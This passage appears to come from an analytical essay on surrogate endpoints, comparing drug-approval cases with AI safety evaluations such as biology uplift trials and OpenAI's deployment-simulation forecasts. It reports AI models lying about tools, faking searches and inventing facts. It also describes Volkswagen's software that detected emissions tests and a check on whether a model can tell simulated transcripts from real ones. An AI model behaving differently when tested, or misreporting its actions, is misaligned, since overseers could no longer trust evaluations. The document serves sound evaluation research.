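Doctors gave hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a synthetic hormone sold as Makena, to pregnant women who had previously had a premature baby. The aim was to protect newborns from death and serious illness. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because it appeared to reduce births before 37 weeks of pregnancy. Babies born later generally do better, so the FDA considered a reduction in these births reasonably likely to predict healthier newborns.

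The approval relied on one trial of 463 women, which researchers had stopped early because the drug seemed so effective. The FDA required a second trial. In *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*, Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020) report randomly assigning 1,708 women at 93 centres in nine countries to weekly injections of the drug or a placebo. The table gives the percentage of women who gave birth early in each trial, taken from *Final Closing Summary*, a presentation by Stein, the head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs.

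| Time of birth | First trial, drug | First trial, placebo | Second trial, drug | Second trial, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

The researchers who planned the first trial expected 37% of women on placebo to give birth before 37 weeks. Instead, 55% did, and the rate among women on the drug was 37%, the same as the rate expected on placebo. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from an unusually high rate of early births in a placebo group of 153 women.

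Covis, which owned Makena by the time of the withdrawal hearing, argued that the women in the second trial were at much lower risk and that the drug might still help women at high risk. The populations did differ. Only 391 of the 1,708 women were in the United States, partly because the drug had already become standard care there. But among those 391 women, 15.6% on the drug and 17.6% on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA also found no benefit among women with three or more risk factors.

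The second trial was large enough to be informative about births before 37 weeks. Its confidence interval excludes a relative reduction of more than 12%, whereas the first trial had found a 32% reduction. The second trial was less informative about newborns. Serious illness or death affected 5.4% of babies in the drug group and 5.2% in the placebo group, and the confidence interval for the relative difference runs from a 32% reduction to a 61% increase. Blackwell and colleagues had expected a rate of 17% on placebo and planned for more than 200 affected babies, but there were about 90.

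This surrogate failed at an earlier step than the others. Prentice's second criterion requires the treatment to affect the surrogate, and in the larger trial it didn't. We still don't know whether a drug that did delay birth would make babies healthier. Stein argues that it might not, because labour may start early in response to harmful conditions in the womb, and keeping the baby there longer might then do no good.

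*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) records that the advisers voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not verified a benefit to newborns, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial. One adviser, the statistician Susan Ellenberg, said the evidence was back where it had been "before anything was studied".

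The advisers also disagreed about whether approval made further research harder. The patient representative said that while Makena was on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial and risk a placebo. Another adviser expected the opposite problem, that women would hesitate to take a drug the FDA had withdrawn. The FDA withdrew Makena and its generic versions in 2023, about 12 years after the approval and more than four years after the last patient's final visit in the second trial.

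### Torcetrapib

Pfizer's torcetrapib never reached the market, because Pfizer tested it against the true endpoint first. The drug looked excellent on cholesterol, raising HDL, the kind associated with fewer heart attacks, by about 72% and lowering LDL, the harmful kind, by about 25%. Pfizer then ran a trial in about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease, all taking a statin, and gave half of them torcetrapib. It stopped the trial in December 2006, when clearly more people had died with the drug than without it. The final count was 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without.

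Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by about five points, which a cholesterol test can't detect. Encainide likewise had an effect that its surrogate didn't measure. But researchers had seen torcetrapib raise blood pressure in earlier trials, and blood pressure is itself a well-validated surrogate for strokes, so they had some warning from a second surrogate. The rise in blood pressure may not explain all the extra deaths, though.

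### HIV drugs and the case for earlier access

Surrogates can also get effective drugs to patients sooner. The FDA set up accelerated approval in 1992, when AIDS was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year and patients could not wait for long trials. The most successful surrogate from that period was viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood.

In March 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to indinavir, a new type of HIV drug, because it reduced viral load and increased the number of immune cells. The ACTG 320 trial then compared two older drugs with the same two drugs plus indinavir in 1,156 patients. Of the patients on two drugs, 11% developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% of those on three, and the changes in viral load matched these results. The researchers stopped the trial in February 1997. By then, the accelerated approval had given patients access to indinavir for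 almost a year, which could determine whether people with advanced AIDS survived.

Viral load had advantages over extra heartbeats as a surrogate. HIV causes AIDS, and the drugs work by stopping the virus from copying itself, so viral load measures what the treatment attacks. An extra heartbeat may only be a sign of a damaged heart. Viral load doesn't measure a drug's side effects, though, so doctors have to monitor those separately.

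Good surrogates also affect which drugs companies try to develop. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that shortening the time to market by one year raises investment in research by 7% to 23%. Without surrogates, companies have less reason to work on diseases that progress slowly, because a trial that measures survival can take up much of a drug's patent term.

### How often surrogates hold up

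A 2024 review in the medical journal *JAMA* covered 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Later trials showed a clinical benefit for 20 of them (43%), yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes because of another surrogate result. The drugs may still help in some of the other 26 indications, since some trials were unfinished and others may have been too small to detect a benefit.

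Published validation is scarce outside cancer too. The FDA lists more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the list doesn't show how strong the evidence is for each one, yet companies treat inclusion as endorsement. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis comparing effects on the surrogate with effects on patients. Only three of the other 15 showed a consistently strong relationship between the two.

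A weak surrogate accepted for one drug can also be used to approve others. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, based on a small increase in a muscle protein, although its own scientific staff had recommended against approval. It later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, no company has completed a study confirming that any of the four helps patients.

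Properly validating a surrogate endpoint is slow even when the data exist. In 2013, researchers began assembling the case for bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. They needed no new patients because earlier trials had measured bone density for decades. The FDA did not accept it for general use in such trials until December 2025.

### What carries over to evaluation branches

Encainide, bevacizumab and hydroxyprogesterone were all approved on surrogate endpoints, but patients did not get the expected benefit. An evaluation branch does the most harm when a low score leads the developer to conclude wrongly that the deployed model is safe. A misleadingly high score also does harm, such as delay and unnecessary restrictions, but the developer can usually correct this later.

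This difference makes the drug statistics hard to apply to branches. The reviews of accelerated approval count drugs that improved a surrogate and then failed to help patients. For a branch, the worst error is missing a real danger. The equivalent in medicine would be a drug that has no effect on the surrogate but a large effect on patients. Researchers know much less about how often that happens, because companies usually abandon a drug that doesn't improve the surrogate. We therefore can't use the 43% figure to estimate how often a reassuring branch score would be right.

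Torcetrapib is a closer parallel, because the cholesterol readings did not reveal the harm, and Pfizer's researchers had to measure blood pressure to detect it. A low virology score from the branch could be falsely reassuring in the same way if the production model is good at something else an attacker needs, such as finding suppliers or persuading a laboratory worker to help. Retraining the branch on more virology would not reveal those skills, so the developer would need a different test.

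CAST's design would transfer well to a test of safety measures. The researchers chose patients whose surrogate results were already favorable and then measured the true endpoint. Similarly, if a mitigation had cut a branch's score from 70% to 40%, a developer could apply it to one copy of the production model, leave another copy unchanged, and randomly assign volunteers to use one of the two on a difficult but harmless laboratory task. If both groups did equally well, the lower score would not reflect a real loss of useful help. Like the random audits that Schultzberg recommends, this test checks cases that the developer would otherwise stop investigating.

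Bevacizumab and hydroxyprogesterone also suggest a much easier precaution, measuring the surrogate again. Developers who choose the best of many results are likely to see the same kind of shrinkage when they repeat the measurement. Suppose a developer tries 20 mitigations, each of which really lowers the branch's score by 5 points, and chance variation in training and testing has a standard deviation of 3 points. The most successful of the 20 will appear to lower the score by about 10.6 points on average. If the developer trains new branches with that mitigation and tests them, the average reduction should fall to about 5 points. Repeating the test takes more computing but no data about harm, so a developer can do it before release.

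The confirmatory trials are harder for AI developers to copy. The CAST researchers reached their conclusion after 78 deaths in ten months because the true endpoint, death, was common among their patients and they could count it directly. A developer can't wait for that many catastrophes, and a volunteer's success at a harmless task is only another surrogate for harm.

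## Whether benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model

A volunteer's success at a harmless laboratory task is still a much closer proxy for real harm than a score on written questions. If higher scores reliably meant that people could do more with a model, developers could use the scores instead of testing volunteers. Researchers have tested this relationship most thoroughly in biology.

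Biology scores began to cause concern in early 2025. Luca Righetti of METR recounts that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. While models scored below experts, developers could cite the scores as a reason to think the models were safe. They can no longer do so when a model outscores experts, but a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

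### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to attempt five tasks in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use models. The participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions for reaching them. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

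Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a core workflow that represents building a virus from scratch. The trial used a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute when these filters weren't blocking anything. They were otherwise the companies' ordinary models, without the virology fine-tuning that OpenAI gave its gpt-oss branch.

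| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The researchers had registered the last row in advance as their main outcome. Four people with models and five without them completed the core workflow. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close (p = 0.059). Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

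Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) This is limited evidence that models helped throughout, because the steps come in sequence. If a few more people with models start a task, the model group can stay ahead at every later step without further help from the models. A statistical analysis that accounted for the sequence estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

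Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks. Their method assumes that the tasks are partly alike and that some participants are generally more capable, so a strong result on one task raises the estimates for the others. They estimate that models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core workflow the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the internet group did slightly better in the raw figures. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it depends on how much the harder tasks resemble cell culture. The modest benefit it suggests is therefore plausible but not established.

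### What the trial could rule out

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core workflow. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

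We can estimate how large a trial would need to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 250 people

That is more than three times the size of Active Site's groups.

Whether the trial was too small depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that uplift studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement. By the same formula, a trial would need about 45 people per group to detect a fivefold improvement. The trial's 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes an effect that large. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not multiply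 novices' success by five, but weak evidence about whether they doubled it.

Completion rates were lower than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core workflow. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

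The forecasters overestimated how often both groups would succeed. They expected success rates of 27% with a model and 12% without. The trial can't rule out that ratio, 2.25, but it does count against the expected gain of 15 percentage points, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with a model to 7 points better. Their biggest mistake was underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner, with or without a model.

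After the respondents learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together. Righetti, who helped run the trial, reports that several people lowered their estimates somewhat. But the results support lower estimates only for models about as helpful as those in the trial.

### Similar models on computer-based tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices many of the same models but kept all the work on a computer. The study, by Scale AI and SecureBio, used eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from non-science backgrounds answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without models.

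In a study by Zhang and colleagues, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large improvement of a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues report that the novices became 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

The table compares some of these results with Active Site's. The first four rows give average scores, and the last two give the share of people who succeeded.

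| Task | With models | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 |
| A biology programming task | 77.8% | 16.7% | 4.7 |
| A long virology design task | 53.4% | 58.2% | 0.9 |
| Cell culture in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.2 |
| Core workflow in the laboratory | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The two studies used similar models, so differences between models can't explain much of why the effect was fourfold in one study and almost none in the other. The participants and scoring differed, but the most likely explanation is that the studies measured different outcomes. Models help a great deal when the task is to produce a correct answer, and much less when someone has to turn that answer into living cells or a finished sample.

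The long virology task doesn't fit this pattern, since it was done entirely on a computer and models still didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the main scientific paper for the task, so the control group already had much of what a model might have found for them. (The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.) Uplift therefore depends on what people could find without the model as well as on the kind of task.

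Novices using models also did worse than the best model did alone, scoring 25% on a molecular biology test compared with the model's 49%. Many didn't know when to trust the answers. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a novice gets from a model even when the novice answers the same questions, and the benefit is smaller still in laboratory work.

Novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but a few participants had found some of those questions online. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time, so the result doesn't mean a novice with a model knows more than a virologist.

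### Wrong advice as well as missing skill

Some people took Active Site's result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a text conversation can't easily teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested these explanations by reanalysing participants' conversations and notebooks from the cloning task. Participants first had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the laboratory work.

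The success rate at the bench in the model group was as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original analysis implied. That analysis counted all 56 people who had requested the correct materials, 12 of whom completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they often used those. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task.

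If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received correct advice and then also succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues picked this part of the trial because they expected models to be useful there, so the finding may not apply to cell culture or virus production. Still, bad plans could have hidden a substantial benefit.

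The models frequently gave incorrect advice in these conversations. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models don't make. The 2026 models also handle poorly written questions much better, which matters for uplift because novices often don't know which details to include in a question, while benchmark questions normally include them.

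### Why the 2025 result doesn't apply to newer models

If poor advice helped cause Active Site's null result, the result doesn't show what novices could do with a model that gives better advice. Many more people could also suddenly complete the core workflow if a new model helped with the one task most people fail.

The way people use models is also changing. Active Site's participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 40% of them never uploaded an image. People with more practice might get better help from the same model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work without a person directing each step.

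Newer models aren't equally good at everything a novice needs, though. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents records from real experiments and asked them to choose the next one. (LAB-Bench is a different, older set of biology questions.) GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well but chose the wrong next step, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An expert might give such a hint without thinking about it, whereas a novice probably couldn't.

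Developers are also making benchmarks that resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that require agents to interpret raw data from routine experiments. Benchmarks based on figures from published papers can leave out the failed experiments and unclear images that people see every day. A test like this should be a better surrogate than a written exam, but it involves no bench work, so its scores would still need checking against a trial.

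### Regular trials as a check on benchmarks

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using their results to calibrate the benchmarks that developers run on every model. A trial for each release would be impractical because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

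Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar proposal and show how the calibration might work. Researchers would use past trials to estimate the coefficients in an equation of this form:

predicted uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Each β is the change in uplift that goes with one extra point on that benchmark. A developer could then use the equation to predict a new model's uplift from its scores. The developer would run another trial as an occasional check, or if the predicted uplift crossed a threshold set in advance. This is trial-level surrogacy, with benchmark scores as the surrogate and uplift as the outcome, so it has the same shortage of data points.

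Suppose a trial in January finds that a model scoring 50% on a benchmark raises novices' success by 5 percentage points, and a trial in July finds that a model scoring 70% raises it by 15 points. A straight line through the two results predicts a 20-point gain for a September model that scores 80%. If each trial's estimate has a standard error of 5 points, which is close to Active Site's figure of about 4 for the core workflow, the 95% interval for the prediction runs from about 5 to 35 points. That range is too wide to help much in deciding how strong the safeguards should be, and it assumes that the line continues beyond the models already tested.

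More trials would narrow the interval, but staffing is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for over a year, and Righetti thinks the main constraint is skilled staff, especially people who can run the operations. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing several models at once is relatively cheap.

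Control groups may become harder to recruit as people get used to working with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many software developers would not join a study that required them to do some of their work without AI. Those who refused may benefit most from AI, so the study probably underestimates how much it speeds up work. Biology novices might be less reluctant to work without AI, but many students now use models every day.

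Researchers can instead give every participant a model and compare the models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This method suits claims about change from one model to the next. To learn how much either model helps compared with the internet alone, researchers would still need an earlier trial with a control group, and errors would build up with each comparison added to the chain.

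Righetti's schedule also assumes that developers can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial, so it doesn't work for models whose weights are already public. If the developer ran its benchmarks on an evaluation branch, a trial of the production model wouldn't calibrate the branch's scores unless the developer had also shown that the two models match.

### Experts have hardly been part of laboratory trials

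The Active Site trial addresses only the danger that models might let beginners do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Critics of this focus on novices often argue that trained biologists are closer to being able to cause serious harm, so even a small improvement in their abilities may matter more. GovAI warns that agents could "raise the ceiling" by letting experts test and refine far more designs than before.

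Comparing uplift as a ratio can hide which group gains more in percentage points. If a model raises novices' chance of completing a difficult project from 1% to 3%, it triples their chance but adds only two percentage points. If it raises experts' chance from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, but the gain is 20 points. Which group adds more risk also depends on how many people in each would attempt the project.

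Experts may benefit more from a model than novices do because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason that novices gained so little while other studies have found models useful to trained researchers. But experts may also benefit less, since they already know much of what a model could tell them. Trials with novices can't settle this, and a benchmark that predicts uplift well for novices might predict it badly for experts.

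Researchers have hardly tested expert uplift in the laboratory. Even the small pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) used Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no experience of such work. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert studies now because these studies will be harder to design. Experts are difficult to recruit, research on something new has no established measure of success, and the work needs stricter oversight if the results could help someone cause harm.

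An expert trial would also have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 75 experts in each group, roughly as many people in total as Active Site recruited. They would need fewer if each expert did one project with a model and another without it, as some of the novices did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. But the two projects would have to be equally difficult, and an expert who worked with the model first might apply what they had learned to the second project.

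## Whether measurements before release predict behaviour in use

Uplift trials test what people can do with a model. A developer also needs to know whether the model will behave with real users as it did in testing. Car regulators faced the same question with Volkswagen's diesels. Drivers bought the same models that had passed the official test, but the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

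### Volkswagen's emissions software

To assess how much a car would pollute on the road, US regulators measured its emissions on rollers in a laboratory while it followed a published pattern of speeds. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that publishing the exact conditions lets independent laboratories repeat the test fairly, but also shows a manufacturer how to recognise it.

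In about 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing software to detect emissions tests, after their supervisors realised that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet new US limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. According to a statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017, the software checked whether the car was following one of the standard speed patterns used in tests. It ran the emission controls properly if the car was following one and cut them back otherwise, which sometimes raised emissions to 35 times the limit. In 2012 some cars developed faults, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. Volkswagen improved the detection with new software that also monitored the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn during a test on rollers.

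Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the gap in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment to measure emissions and drove them on five routes in California. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both emitted about half the limit or less on the laboratory test, even though that test included a cold start, which normally raises emissions, and the engines were already warm on the road.

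The third car mostly met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly roads, so a high reading on the road didn't prove cheating. One of the Volkswagens met the limit while cruising at a steady speed on flat motorway, so a road test could also miss cheating.

Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for its cars' emissions for more than a year. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says about 590,000 vehicles in the United States were affected. In September 2015 the agency, which enforces US emissions limits, accused the company of cheating on emissions tests and began screening other cars for similar software. Contag and colleagues later examined 926 versions of engine software and found a possible cheating function in 406. They could search the software directly, but nobody can yet search a language model's weights for a hidden rule as reliably, so it is more important to compare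 tests with real use.

### Europe's road test

A laboratory test can mislead even if nobody cheats, because it may not resemble ordinary driving. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) states that diesel cars emitted substantially more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the official laboratory test. In January 2011, more than four years before the Volkswagen scandal, the European Commission set up a group to develop a road test.

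The regulation capped the ratio of a car's road emissions to the legal limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. The cap was first 2.1, or 168 milligrams. A later step required cars to meet the limit itself, with a margin allowed for the inaccuracy of portable equipment. The European Commission (2015) had announced a ratio of 1.5 for this step, or 120 milligrams, applying to new models from January 2020. At the time of the announcement, the average excess was 400%.

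Road tests can also mislead, because a tester could make almost any car fail by driving aggressively, or help it pass by driving very gently. The regulation therefore also restricts how people may drive during the test. An AI developer that wants to measure behaviour in use must similarly decide which conversations count as normal.

### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that uses real conversations to forecast a model's behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

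1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model, which the company has not yet released, write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader, another language model with fixed instructions, count how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

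They tested the method on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and they exclude business accounts and chats with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

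Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumed that each behaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The other relied on OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts covered only nine of the 20 behaviours.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched for something.

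| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools was good even though the rate had tripled. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong.

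Across all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Inventing facts was more than 100 times as common as the rarest behaviour, so any sensible forecast would get much of the ranking right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Schultzberg's warning about pooling unlike changes applies here too.

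Trial-level surrogacy requires predicting changes, which is a harder test. For the nine behaviours with difficult prompts, Williams and colleagues list the simulated and actual rates before and after each of the three releases. The correlation between the 27 simulated and actual changes is about 0.6 on a logarithmic scale, which gives an R² of about 0.36. Noise partly explains why the correlation is not higher, because some samples contained only one or two cases of a behaviour such as extremist content. The 27 changes also come from only three releases, so they are much weaker evidence than 27 separate trials would be.

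When a rate actually changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in seven. In three of the prompts' six misses, all three on extremist content, neither model produced any cases in response, so the prompts predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine, about what we would expect from guessing.

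A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it can't tell which of these two records applies, but it can see how large a change the simulation predicts. By the published rates, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least 1.5-fold and got the direction right for 10 of them. That is a good record for deciding which behaviours to investigate, though it is based on few predictions.

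The simulation did not beat the forecast of no change overall. It was more accurate for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, but the test that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance showed no significant advantage (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts, which gives common behaviours more weight. The simulation's forecast for lying about tools improved its score a great deal, but its forecasts for invented facts and calculator hacking cancelled the gain. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were also close to GPT-5.2's, which made the forecast of no change hard to beat.

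### The update after release

OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but Williams and colleagues explain that they finished the final ones after the release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before releasing the model. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day. They then found and corrected two mistakes, one in the calculation for the difficult prompts and one in copying a figure.

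| Version of the forecasts | Closer than a forecast of no change | Closer than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing the results | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting the mistakes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The team made the April forecasts before seeing the results, so it couldn't have adjusted them to fit. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, whose advantage over the difficult prompts was not statistically significant. The corrected advantage is only just significant, and Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. We know this because they published every version. If OpenAI had disclosed its thresholds for gpt-oss in the same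 way, outsiders could have checked those too.

### Tracing the errors

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs, or because people talk to the new model about different things. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by rerunning GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations.

They first had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in actual use, so any large difference in the rates had to come from the test environment. They then compared these replies with the ones GPT-5.4 wrote in conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2. The model and the environment were the same in both sets, so the difference had to come from the conversations.

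The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT's users get. They have since fixed this. This is encouraging, because a company can correct its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the researchers haven't yet reported forecasts for a later ChatGPT model that would show how much the fix helps.

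How often a behaviour occurred also depended on the conversations. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. OpenAI also adjusts its models' instructions after release, which may explain part of this variation. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

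The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task. A developer can't let an untested model do this on live systems, because it might cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger model than GPT-5.4 might still be able to tell the difference.

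Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. WildChat's conversations are with much older models, so a more recent public collection might give better predictions.

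### Whether the model can tell that it is under test

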